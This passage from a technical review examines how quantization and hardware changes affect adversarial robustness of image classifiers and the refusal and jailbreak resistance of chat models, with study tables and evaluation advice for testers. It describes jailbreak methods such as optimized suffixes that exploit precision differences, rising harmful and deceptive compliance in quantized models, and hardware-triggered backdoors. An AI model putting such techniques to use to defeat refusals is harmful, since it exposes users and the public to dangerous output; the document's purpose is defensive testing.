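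Costa and Pinto conclude that whenever a defence worked at full precision, it also worked after quantization. They count a defence as working if accuracy under attack stays within 20 percentage points of the undefended model's clean accuracy. Their results support this conclusion for the attacks they ran, but they did not run a gradient attack through the rounding.

### Three orders of work

A developer can apply adversarial training before, during or after quantization. Training first and then applying post-training quantization (PTQ) takes the least compute, and it is the only option for someone who cannot retrain a finished robust model. It preserves the robust weights as closely as the number format allows. In Costa and Pinto's tests, converting the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model to 8 bits reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. At lower precision the weights change more, and no training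 step corrects the margins that become negative.

Combining adversarial training with QAT lets the weights adapt to both attacks and rounding. At each step, the developer attacks a simulated quantized model, then updates the weights using the straight-through estimator. The attack also relies on the estimator's approximate gradients. If these gradients are poor, training can reward a network for blocking the attack instead of for being robust.

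Lin and colleagues ran PGD adversarial training on three CIFAR-10 networks, two of them with 2-bit activations. One of the 2-bit networks clips activations to between 0 and 6 (ReLU6), and the other applies tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Direct PGD (%) | PGD images carried over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47 | 50.51 | 65.58 |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97 | 48.90 | 59.44 |
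| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60 | 71.03 | 61.57 |

The tanh network shows a clear sign of gradient masking, because adversarial images made on another model did more damage than the direct attack. Its apparent 20-point gain in robustness from quantization may therefore not be real. An earlier paper had proposed this kind of network as a defence based on its results under direct attack. The ReLU6 network shows no such sign of masking. Even with 2-bit activations, it lost only 1.6 points under direct PGD, though it lost 4.5 on clean images and 6.1 on adversarial images made on another model. Adversarial training can therefore survive severe quantization when the quantization is part of training, although a stronger attack than PGD might find a larger loss.

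The remaining option is to compress the model first and then train it briefly on adversarial inputs. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, using INT8 quantization and pruning that removed 80% of the weights. They used six image datasets, with convolutional networks and vision transformers, and report that a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning gave compressed models robustness comparable to that of full-size models trained adversarially from scratch. Both the training and the final model need less computation, and a developer can start from an ordinary model with no defence.

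In smaller experiments, Thorsteinsson and colleagues found that compressed models lost both clean and robust accuracy without fine-tuning, the usual repair. When they fine-tuned compressed robust models on clean images only, clean accuracy recovered but robustness fell significantly. Someone who monitored only clean accuracy would think the repair had succeeded. A tester should therefore ask for a deployed model's full training history, including any fine-tuning after conversion.

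Thorsteinsson and colleagues attacked at the standard 8/255, using PGD and the two Auto-PGD parts of AutoAttack. They left out Square Attack, the gradient-free part, so gradient masking could inflate their measured robustness more than it would in a full AutoAttack run. None of these studies compares all three orders on the same network. A fair comparison would give each order the same architecture, bit width, budget and amount of training, then test each converted model with direct, transfer and gradient-free attacks. Until such a comparison exists for a similar model, PTQ of a robust checkpoint is a sensible starting point at 8 bits. If fresh attacks show a large loss of robustness, adversarial fine-tuning through the simulated rounding is the natural next step.

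### Input transformations and detectors

The other two defences that Costa and Pinto tested work on the input and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, then flags the image as adversarial if the classifier's outputs for the original and squeezed versions differ by more than a threshold. PixelDefend cleans each image with a generative model. Both did well against small perturbations but became less effective as the perturbations grew.

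These results are weak evidence of robustness, because the test reused images made to fool the undefended models. Costa and Pinto did not attack the defence and the classifier together because, they argued, such defences mask gradients. But gradient masking is a reason to use an adaptive attack, such as the one Athalye and colleagues had already used to break PixelDefend. Feature Squeezing did no better under direct attack. When Lin and colleagues applied a 5-bit version to a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8/255 was 2%, compared with 1% without the defence. At 2/255, the defence raised accuracy from 56% to 64% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 77% to 72% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

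Quantization also causes problems for detectors, because their thresholds depend on the classifier's exact outputs. Suppose the two sets of class probabilities usually differ by up to 0.30 on clean images, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.35. If rounding adds 0.10 to the difference on some images, the detector will start to flag clean ones. Raising the threshold fixes the false alarms but also lets through adversarial images with larger differences. The tester should use clean images to reset the threshold on the quantized model, then attack the classifier and detector together and report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

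Memory and speed also limit what a small device can run. Bernhard and colleagues cite a microcontroller family with at most 384 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of storage. Training-based defences are the easiest to deploy because they add no computation when the model runs. Feature Squeezing does add computation, since it runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed image. Costa and Pinto say that a chip with signal-processing or floating-point hardware makes input defences more practical. PixelDefend is the least suitable of the six. Its network grows with image size, and hardware limitations led Costa and Pinto to test it only on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10.

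### Combining or switching precisions

Adversarial images often transfer poorly between precisions, so combining several precisions may work as a defence. Bernhard and colleagues combined a full-precision network with versions at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The system answers only if at least four of the five networks agree on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN. It answered for 87% of clean images in both datasets, and 90% of those answers were correct on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN.

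The system rejected or correctly classified 60% of the CIFAR-10 images and 84% of the SVHN images made on the full-precision network with the Carlini-Wagner attack. With SPSA, it did so for 41% and 80%. For the remaining images, at least four networks agreed on the same wrong answer, although the attack had targeted only one network. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model, because that attacker can target all five networks together.

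A related idea is to choose one precision at random for each input. The attacker then cannot know which version will process the image, but can attack the average loss over all of them:

L̄(x′) = Σ_b p_b · L(f_b, x′)

Here f_b is the network at b bits and p_b is the chance that the system selects it. Croce and Hein showed that averaging gradients in this way works against other randomized defences. It would fail here only if few images fooled several precisions at once. The evidence suggests that such images are not rare at low precision. Of the FGSM images that fooled Bernhard's 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, 37% also fooled the other four networks, although FGSM did not optimize for this. At higher precision the versions may be almost identical, as Rehman and Shafique found for their full-precision and INT8 brain-signal decoders.

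Random switching between precisions also gives the attacker a new chance with each attempt. If an image fools the model at three of five equally likely precisions, one attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 94% of the time. To test such a defence, the tester should attack the average loss across precisions with the straight-through estimator, then run each resulting image through the model at every precision. The average accuracy measures robustness to a single attempt. If the attacker can retry, an image should count as robust only when the model classifies it correctly at every precision.

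### Different weights on every device

Phone apps usually contain the same model on every phone, so an attacker can extract it from one device and prepare attacks for all the others. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each device slightly different weights. Its method, BMO, separates each row of a weight matrix into its length and direction. It adds random noise to the largest entries of the direction, rescales the direction to length 1, and multiplies by the original length. This is meant to preserve clean accuracy while moving the decision boundary enough to stop attacks made on another device from working.

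At a noise level of 0.5, the defence protected against 58.34% of attacks at full precision and 55.30% after 16-bit quantization. At noise levels of 0.8 and above, the 16-bit version did better than the full-precision one. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show that quantization weakens the defence.

Sixteen-bit rounding is also a mild test. The noise at level 0.5 has half the standard deviation of the direction entries. If the largest weight is ten standard deviations from zero, the noise spans about 1,600 rounding steps at 16 bits, about six at 8 bits and a third of a step at 4 bits. At 4 bits, rounding could erase much of the difference between devices. The result is therefore weak evidence that the defence works on the INT8 and INT4 models that phones often run.

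The protection rate also differs from robust accuracy because Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model outputs the attacker's chosen class. An image that produces a different wrong answer counts as protected. The method depends on keeping the original weights secret. When the attacker had them, the protection rate reached only 45.99%, even at the highest noise level. An attacker who collects models from many devices may be able to reconstruct the original weights, because averaging 100 copies with independent noise would reduce the noise to a tenth.

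In the same study, adversarial training scored 0%. That result is hard to reconcile with the robustness others have measured in adversarially trained models under direct attack, although this comparison used perturbation budgets as high as 0.1, or about 25/255. BMO and adversarial training also address different threats. BMO does not stop an attacker who has extracted a device's model from fooling that device, so it cannot replace a defence that makes each model more robust.

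### Why the studies disagree

Lin and colleagues conclude that ordinary quantization makes networks more vulnerable. Costa and Pinto conclude that it makes them more robust, and Bernhard and colleagues conclude that it offers little protection. Much of the disagreement comes from weak attacks on undefended models. Under FGSM at about 8/255, moving from full precision to 4 bits lowered accuracy from 39% to 19% in Lin's CIFAR-10 network but raised it from 12% to 18% in Bernhard's. The networks and training methods differed, and Lin rounded only the activations while Bernhard also rounded the weights. But when Bernhard and colleagues used SPSA, accuracy was 0% at both precisions, so the FGSM figures mostly measured how well one gradient step worked on each network.

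An undefended classifier has almost no robustness to lose, so a large measured change in either direction usually means the attack has become more or less effective. In a defended model, bit width determines how much rounding can disturb the defence. The 2-bit ReLU6 network lost little robustness to PGD because it had adapted to the rounding during training, so a robust checkpoint that a converter rounds to 2 bits after training may lose more.

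## Refusals and jailbreak resistance of quantized language models

A chat model's refusals depend on its weights, just as the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier does. Developers train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it to answer helpfully and to refuse harmful requests. Post-training quantization rounds the fine-tuned weights, usually without any check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

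Language models are also harder to evaluate than image classifiers. A classifier's output can be checked against the image's correct label, but a person or another model has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. Errors in that judgement can be larger than the effect of quantization.

### What to measure

The most basic test measures the share of plainly harmful requests that a model fulfils. Prompt sets for this test include SORRY-Bench, AdvBench, HEx-PHI and Do-Not-Answer. Researchers often call this share the attack success rate, even though the requests are not disguised. A model that passes this test can still fail a jailbreak test, which uses prompts altered to defeat the refusal. Some of these prompts add a suffix, a string of text found by automated search, to the end of the request.

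Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. XSTest measures it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that refused everything would give no harmful answers, so a fall in harmful answers is an improvement only if over-refusal has not risen. Many services also run a guard model, a classifier that blocks harmful prompts or answers. The tester should test the chat model and the guard separately before testing them together.

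Multiple-choice questions about safety are easier to score, but they do not measure refusal. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits using GPTQ. The model's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, while its rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

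### How 4-bit methods choose what to preserve

Plain INT4 quantization splits the weights into small groups, often of 128, and sets each group's step size from its smallest and largest values. It uses no data, so it does not account for which weights matter most.

AWQ and GPTQ both use calibration text. AWQ finds the inputs to each layer that tend to be large, because errors in the weights that multiply them change the layer's output most. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the inputs down to compensate. For example, with a rounding step of 0.1, a weight of 0.123 rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.023. If the weight is first multiplied by 4, it becomes 0.492 and rounds to 0.5. Because the input is divided by 4, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.125, an error of 0.002. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far.

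Both methods try to keep each layer's output close to the original on the calibration text. The usual measure is the reconstruction error:

E = ‖WX − Q(W)X‖²

W holds the layer's weights, Q(W) the rounded weights and X the layer's inputs. The error is a sum over all the calibration text, and ordinary text contains few harmful requests. Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 positions with an error of 1 each, and only one of them affects a refusal. If a change cuts the error by 1% at the other 999 positions but multiplies it by ten at that one, the total falls from 1,000 to about 999, which counts as an improvement under this method.

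A small error can also change the answer, because the first few words largely determine whether a model refuses. If the opening word of a refusal outscores "Sure" by 0.4, an error of 0.5 in favour of "Sure" makes the model start to comply, and each later word depends on that start.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares four objectives for quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 4-bit weights and activations. The version with the lowest squared reconstruction error, 0.437, also had the lowest SafetyBench accuracy, 57.2%. The version with the highest accuracy, 60.1%, had an error of 0.456. The full-precision model scored 62.6%. This shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to SafetyBench accuracy, but the differences are small and SafetyBench does not test refusal.

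### Qwen3-4B at four precisions

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of safety with other abilities. It tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in BF16 (a 16-bit floating-point format) and in three quantized versions. Each test used 300 prompts, with five worked examples before each prompt because they made the model's answers more coherent. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the answers.

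| Share of prompts (%) | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 14.67 | 13.33 | 11.00 | 19.00 |
| Deceptive answers (DeceptionBench) | 42.67 | 47.00 | 45.33 | 53.67 |
| Explicit instructions followed (InFoBench) | 83.33 | 80.33 | 77.67 | 82.33 |
| Ordinary user requests met (WildChat) | 66.00 | 62.67 | 62.33 | 57.67 |

At INT4, the model followed explicit instructions almost as well as before, but it complied with more harmful and deceptive requests. Agnihotri and colleagues call this uneven loss "jagged robustness". They suggest that quantization does the most damage when requests are subtle or vague, since DeceptionBench is more ambiguous than SORRY-Bench and real user requests are vaguer than those in InFoBench.

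Some of these differences could be chance. If the answers at two precisions are independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is 300. For SORRY-Bench this gives 3.05 percentage points, so the INT4 rise of 4.33 points is about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence. The rise in deception is 11 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. That is stronger, but the table contains 12 comparisons with BF16. If quantization had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one would be this large.

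Every version answered the same prompts, so the samples are not independent. A paired comparison counts only the prompts whose outcome changed. INT4 fulfilled 13 more harmful requests than BF16. If 20 prompts changed from refusal to compliance and 7 changed the other way, the difference is 13/√27, or 2.5 standard errors. If the counts are 50 and 37, it is only 1.4. Testers should therefore keep the outcome for each prompt as well as the totals. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the tests with different random seeds or calculate confidence intervals.

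AWQ and plain INT4 both use 4-bit weights, but harmful compliance fell with AWQ and rose with INT4. The fall is about 1.3 standard errors, so the evidence that AWQ made the model safer is about as weak as the evidence that INT4 made it more dangerous. Whether or not these changes are real, a result for one 4-bit method should not be assumed to hold for another.

A second experiment on the same model found almost no change. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 313 forbidden prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, using a grader that scores the harm in each answer. The model gave harmful answers to 4.8% of them in BF16, 3.8% in INT8 and 4.8% in NF4, a 4-bit format whose levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. Over-refusal on 320 harmless prompts was also steady, at 2.8%, 3.4% and 2.5% respectively.

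The two experiments used different 4-bit formats, prompts and judges, so their results do not necessarily conflict. With 313 prompts and such low rates, Prosvirnin and colleagues could also have missed a rise of about 3 points.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also looked inside the models, estimating which words each was ready to use just before its answer began. They then counted the words related to danger and those related to compliance. In Qwen3-4B, danger words separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well in NF4 as in BF16, but compliance words became relatively more common on harmful prompts. They interpret this as a smaller margin of safety, although the model's answers were no more harmful. A jailbreak test on the same versions would show whether the smaller margin makes the model easier to jailbreak.

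### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Quantization can damage a small model so badly that its answers become incoherent. When Agnihotri and colleagues quantized Qwen3-1.7B to INT4, its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. When asked for an insult, the quantized model kept repeating phrases about "insinuating". The researchers counted an answer as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones. On 450 SORRY-Bench prompts, incoherent answers rose from 3.1% in BF16 to 42% at INT4.

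The judge's compliance score for the same model rose from 56.7% to 77.6% after quantization. The judge counted 349 of the 450 answers as compliant, but only 261 of the 450 were coherent, so at least 88 incoherent answers were counted as compliant. Between 160 and 261 answers (36–58%) were both coherent and compliant, compared with 54–57% in BF16. The quantized model may therefore have given fewer usable harmful answers than the original, although a repetitive answer can still contain something harmful.

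In a more extreme case, Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, a method that rounds weights and activations to 8 bits. The model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, but automatic classifiers put the attack success rate at 100% on both Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, up from 5.4% and 9.3%. The researchers noticed the failure and left this combination out of their overall comparison.

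Judges can also misclassify careful answers. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested one model whose extra safety training rewarded it for offering a safe alternative instead of a bare refusal. It typically said that the request was illegal and then suggested something else. A check for standard refusal phrases found no refusals, while the StrongREJECT grader classed 34.5% of the answers as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute both results largely to the style of the answers.

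Such errors cancel out in a comparison only if they are equally common at both precisions. Let t be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The measured rate is then

m = t · s + (1 − t) · f

With t = 10%, s = 90% and f = 5%, the judge's measured rate is 13.5%. If quantization makes the harmless answers more rambling and f rises to 15%, the measured rate rises to 22.5%, although the true rate has not changed.

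The judge should therefore have a separate category for incoherent answers. A person who does not know which model wrote each answer should check a sample from every precision. The most useful prompts to read are those on which the verdict changed between precisions, because they account for all of the measured difference.

### Prompts on which two precisions disagree

Ordinary prompt sets, like clean images, are a weak test because an attacker can look for inputs that exploit the difference between the two models, such as prompts that the full-precision model refuses and the quantized model answers. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for one suffix that would have this effect on many requests, using unmodified copies of Qwen3-4B. (Tampering with the weights so that a model misbehaves once quantized is a different threat.) They tuned the suffix on 24 SORRY-Bench requests and tested it on the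 other 426, judging the answers in two ways.

| Harmful compliance (%) | BF16 | INT4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, no suffix | 35.92 | 44.13 | 8.22 |
| Model judge, with suffix | 32.63 | 46.24 | 13.62 |
| Refusal-phrase check, no suffix | 38.26 | 46.24 | 7.98 |
| Refusal-phrase check, with suffix | 44.60 | 80.05 | 35.45 |

According to the model judge, the suffix widened the gap by 5.4 points, of which 3.3 came from BF16 refusing more often. INT4 compliance rose by only 2.1 points, which is well within sampling error. The refusal-phrase check shows a much larger effect because the suffix made the INT4 model start many answers as if it were complying. Agnihotri and colleagues say that only some of these answers contained harmful content, and they describe the effect as modest.

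The choice of judge mattered more than the number format. Without the suffix, the BF16 model's compliance rate was 35.9% here but 14.7% in the earlier SORRY-Bench test, which used a different judge. The two tests also used different samples of prompts, but the 21-point difference is still a reason not to compare a full-precision rate from one paper with a quantized rate from another.

In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the search easier by looking for a separate suffix for each request. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, runs two versions of a model side by side and counts a success when the higher-precision version refuses and the lower-precision one appears to comply. They ran it on 50 AdvBench requests, mostly with older models of about 7 billion parameters.

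| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies (%) | BF16 refuses, INT16 complies (%) | INT16 refuses, INT8 complies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78.0 | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 68.0 | 64.0 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of values with less precision. This difference was enough for the search to find a disagreement on most requests. When Wang and colleagues loaded the model twice at the same precision, the outputs were identical, so random variation between runs does not explain the result.

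These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would jailbreak the models. Wang and colleagues write that more than two-thirds of harmful queries can bypass Llama-2's safeguards "solely by changing inference precision", but every success also needed a suffix optimized for that request. Random suffixes produced a disagreement on 2% of requests for Vicuna and none for Llama-2. The judge also checked only for standard phrases in the first sentence, a kind of check that exaggerated the suffix's effect on Qwen3-4B.

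The higher-precision version can also be the weaker one. In a shorter search, PrecisionDiff found prompts that BF16 refused and FP16 answered for 62–92% of requests, depending on the model, and prompts with the opposite result for 52–72%. Many optimized prompts are evidently so close to the boundary between refusal and compliance that any numerical change can switch the model's response in either direction. A list of jailbreaks that the full-precision model resists therefore cannot show that the quantized model resists them too. The tester has to run the search on the quantized model and then confirm the results in the deployed runtime.

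### Why earlier studies disagree

Al Hakim and colleagues summarize earlier research on quantization and refusal, which gave mixed results. Kumar and colleagues (2024) reported that heavy quantization made models easier to jailbreak but that moderate quantization could make them more resistant. Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that quantized models were more resistant to transferred attacks but less resistant to direct ones. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) and Chen and colleagues (2025), whose repair method is called Q-resafe, both found that post-training quantization could weaken safety and that quantization-aware training did more harm.

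Belkhiter's result matches the pattern in image classifiers, where inputs optimized on the full-precision model often stop working after rounding. Testing only jailbreaks optimized on the full-precision model may therefore make quantization look like a defence. Quantization-aware training raises a different problem because it updates the weights again. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, much as fine-tuning on clean images weakened robust classifiers.

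The quantization method also matters. Al Hakim and colleagues tested five methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful answers, and the last three give the percentage of safe answers on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

| Version | Do-Not-Answer, harmful | HEx-PHI, harmful | English, safe | Korean, safe | Arabic, safe |
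|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 6.1 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| FP8 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 82.3 | 14.6 | 30.4 |
| LLM.int8() | 5.6 | 8.7 | 83.1 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 6.2 | 10.3 | 82.2 | 13.0 | 26.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6.7 | 11.0 | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 6.0 | 9.0 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |

FP8 (8-bit floating point) and LLM.int8() stayed closest to full precision overall. Al Hakim and colleagues credit this to dynamic quantization, which sets the step sizes while the model runs. But both methods also use 8 bits, while GPTQ and AWQ use 4. SmoothQuant, which also uses 8 bits but sets its step sizes in advance, was nearly as stable on Llama and Qwen, so the number of bits probably explains much of the difference.

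Al Hakim and colleagues found that GPTQ reduced safe answers by 16.5 points in Arabic but only 4.6 in English, so an English-only test would have missed the largest losses. Calibration data may be part of the reason, because standard calibration sets are mostly English. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it used each method's standard settings and did not vary the calibration data. A fall in safe answers can also mean more nonsensical answers rather than more harmful ones, because the study counted nonsensical answers separately. In Korean, most of the problem existed before quantization, since the full-precision model gave safe answers only 15.2% of the time.

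Model size may also affect how well jailbreak resistance survives quantization. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, quantized two Llama-2 models to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Attack success on AdvBench rose from 28.1% to 32.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 9.0% to 8.3% for the 13-billion one. On Malicious Instruct, it rose by 3 points for the smaller model and fell by 2 for the larger, but that set has only 100 prompts, so these changes amount to two or three answers each. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate rounding errors better, and Kharinaev's group also found larger models more consistent.

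### Methods that try to preserve refusals

One approach changes what the quantization method optimizes. Wee and colleagues compare the quantized model with two references: the fine-tuned chat model and the same model before fine-tuning. Their loss is

L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

KL measures how far apart two sets of word probabilities are. The probabilities p_Q come from the quantized model, p_FT from the fine-tuned model and p_PT from the original model before fine-tuning. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the fine-tuned one. The second pushes it away from the original model, using only the 500 tokens on which the fine-tuned and original models differ most. The method needs no special safety data and took about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for the standard method it extends.

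It raised SafetyBench accuracy from 57.5% to 60.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 48.9% to 49.7% on Llama-2 7B and from 66.5% to 66.8% on Qwen2-7B. The Llama-3.1-8B gain may be somewhat inflated, because Wee and colleagues compared values of α on the same model and benchmark. That score varied by one or two points as α changed, so gains of less than one point on the other models are weak evidence. Wee and colleagues also report that Qwen2-7B resisted AdvBench prompts better than it did with the other 4-bit methods.

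Another approach keeps the most important weights in 16-bit format. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight the score

S = I_safe − β · I_gen

where I_safe is the average squared gradient of a loss on safety data, I_gen is the same quantity on general text, and β sets the balance. A large gradient means that a small change in the weight has a large effect. They add a similar score for social bias, keep the weights with the highest totals and quantize the rest with AWQ.

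On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers rose from 24.7% with ordinary AWQ to 89.1% in Arabic, and from 9.6% to 66.1% in Korean. But the main results come from models that keep 60% of their weights in 16 bits and the rest in 4 bits. These models average 11.2 bits per weight, so they are only 30% smaller than the originals, whereas 4-bit quantization makes a model 75% smaller. Keeping 20% of the weights in 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that setting, the rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer was still lower than at full precision (4.8% against 6.1%), but SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

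The size of the Arabic gain also needs an explanation, because the full-precision model gave safe answers only 31.9% of the time and the method did much more than preserve its behaviour. The partly quantized model may just refuse more often, so a tester should measure over-refusal in Arabic and Korean before relying on the result. The scoring rule used by Al Hakim and colleagues is also not clearly better than the one from Q-resafe. When they chose weights with the Q-resafe rule, the model gave fewer harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer at every setting they tried, though their own rule did better on HEx-PHI.

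Wang and colleagues suggest a less resource-intensive version of the same idea. They found that differences between precisions grew most in the input layers, the first attention layers and the final output layers, and propose keeping only those in higher precision. They also suggest that safety training with quantized weights may help, because Guanaco, which its developers fine-tuned in 4-bit form, resisted PrecisionDiff better than some other models. But Llama-2, which had no such training, resisted it even better.

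Developers can also prepare a model before anyone quantizes it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short training stage after ordinary safety training. This stage estimates each update from the safety loss at randomly altered weights, which favours weights where small changes do little harm to safety. The training concentrates on the layers where random noise or quantization weakens safety most.

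*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses quantization to repair damage from harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on data in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. They then quantized it to 8 bits, choosing settings that kept its internal activations on harmless prompts close to the originals while pushing those on harmful prompts away from them. The average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by only 0.7 points. This shows that the choice of settings can greatly change how often a model refuses, even at 8 bits, but it does not show that the method can restore refusals lost to quantization.

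### Filters, guard models and the cache

A filter outside the chat model does not depend on preserving that model's weights. MOMAT, the system that Li and colleagues built for small devices, uses a separate full-precision model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers. It compares this list with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts, and a small classifier determines whether to block the request. With 4-bit Llama-2 7B, the filter reduced attack success from 32.5% to zero on AdvBench and from 28.0% to zero on Malicious Instruct. With 4-bit Mistral-7B, it reduced attack success from 68.2% and 67.5%, respectively, to zero. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase.

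A result of zero on two fixed prompt sets is weak evidence that the filter would stop a determined attacker. Li and colleagues report no attack adapted to the filter, and Nasr and colleagues found that adapted attacks usually defeated defences with similarly good published results. Any prompt that gets past the filter reaches the same quantized chat model, whose own refusals are as weak as before. Li and colleagues report speed and energy savings for a special memory chip that they simulated.

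If the developer also quantizes the guard model, its scores may shift so that the original blocking threshold no longer suits them, as can happen with detectors for adversarial images. The tester can run the original and quantized guards on the same labelled prompts and answers to see whether the threshold needs resetting, then attack the guard and the chat model together. Changes in language or topic need separate tests.

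Some runtimes also quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens for reuse. In a chat service, these tokens include the system prompt, which often contains safety instructions. Cache rounding can therefore affect a refusal even if the weights are unchanged, and its errors may matter more as a conversation grows. A tester can isolate this effect by keeping the weights fixed and running the same short and long conversations, each ending with the harmful request, at each cache precision.

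## Moving a model to other hardware

Unlike quantization, moving a finished model to another chip doesn't change its weights, but it usually changes the outputs slightly. The difference rarely matters on ordinary inputs. But adversarial inputs often lie close to a decision boundary, so a tester who makes them on one machine and checks them on another can mistake the effect of rounding differences for robustness.

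### Why identical weights give different numbers

Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so a computer rounds after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the total. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) illustrate this in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* with a toy format that rounds every number above 10 to a multiple of 10. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. If the computer first subtracts 5 from 4, it gets −1, and adding that to 7 gives 6.

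Grouping the terms of a sum differently also changes the result on real chips. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of the entries in a 100 × 100 matrix where every entry is 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, because the two GPUs use different multiplication routines, which group the terms differently.

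One layer of a neural network may add thousands of products for each output, and many parts of the system influence the order of the additions. On a CPU, the order depends on how many numbers the chip can process in one instruction and how many cores share the work. On a GPU, it also depends on the algorithm. GPU libraries contain several algorithms for the same convolution, and some transform the numbers first, which loses a little precision. Many frameworks choose by auto-tuning, which means they time each candidate once, just before the first inference, and keep the fastest. Other activity on the machine can affect these timings and change which algorithm they choose.

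Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms with one version of TensorFlow. For a single model and input, they got up to 26 different sets of class probabilities. Each of the 64 CPU platforms gave the same results on every run, but results differed between platforms, with 3 to 16 different outputs depending on the model. Each of the 11 GPU platforms gave results that no other platform matched, and 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied from run to run. One P100 GPU produced four different outputs in 33 runs on the same image.

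The number of cores also affects whether different CPUs give different outputs. Nine generations of CPU gave five different outputs when each had two cores, but only three when each had 16. With the work spread over more cores, each core had too little to do to use its widest instructions, so some of the differences between chips disappeared. A tester with many kinds of device can save work by grouping those that give bit-identical outputs on a varied set of inputs, since each group probably needs only one attack.

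Native INT8 execution removes some of the differences between devices. Integer addition is exact, so a runtime that adds products of 8-bit integers in a 32-bit integer gets the same total in any order, provided the total fits. Devices may still round that total back to 8 bits differently, or compute some layers in floating point. Rounding can amplify the resulting differences, just as it can amplify an adversarial perturbation.

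### When a label can change

Let z₁ be the highest class score on one device and z₂ the second highest. Suppose that no score changes by more than h when the model moves to another device. In the worst case the highest score falls by h and the runner-up rises by h, so

new gap ≥ (z₁ − h) − (z₂ + h) = (z₁ − z₂) − 2h

The label can therefore change only if the original gap, z₁ − z₂, is at most 2h. Even then it may not change, because the two scores may move in the same direction.

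The number format has a large effect on h. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000002 apart, and BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose the gaps on clean images are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If h is 0.00001, about two images in a million are close enough to the boundary to change label. If h is 0.125, 2.5% of images are. This explains why Schlögl and colleagues found that label changes were rare and did not show up in test accuracy, and why low-precision language models are less stable.

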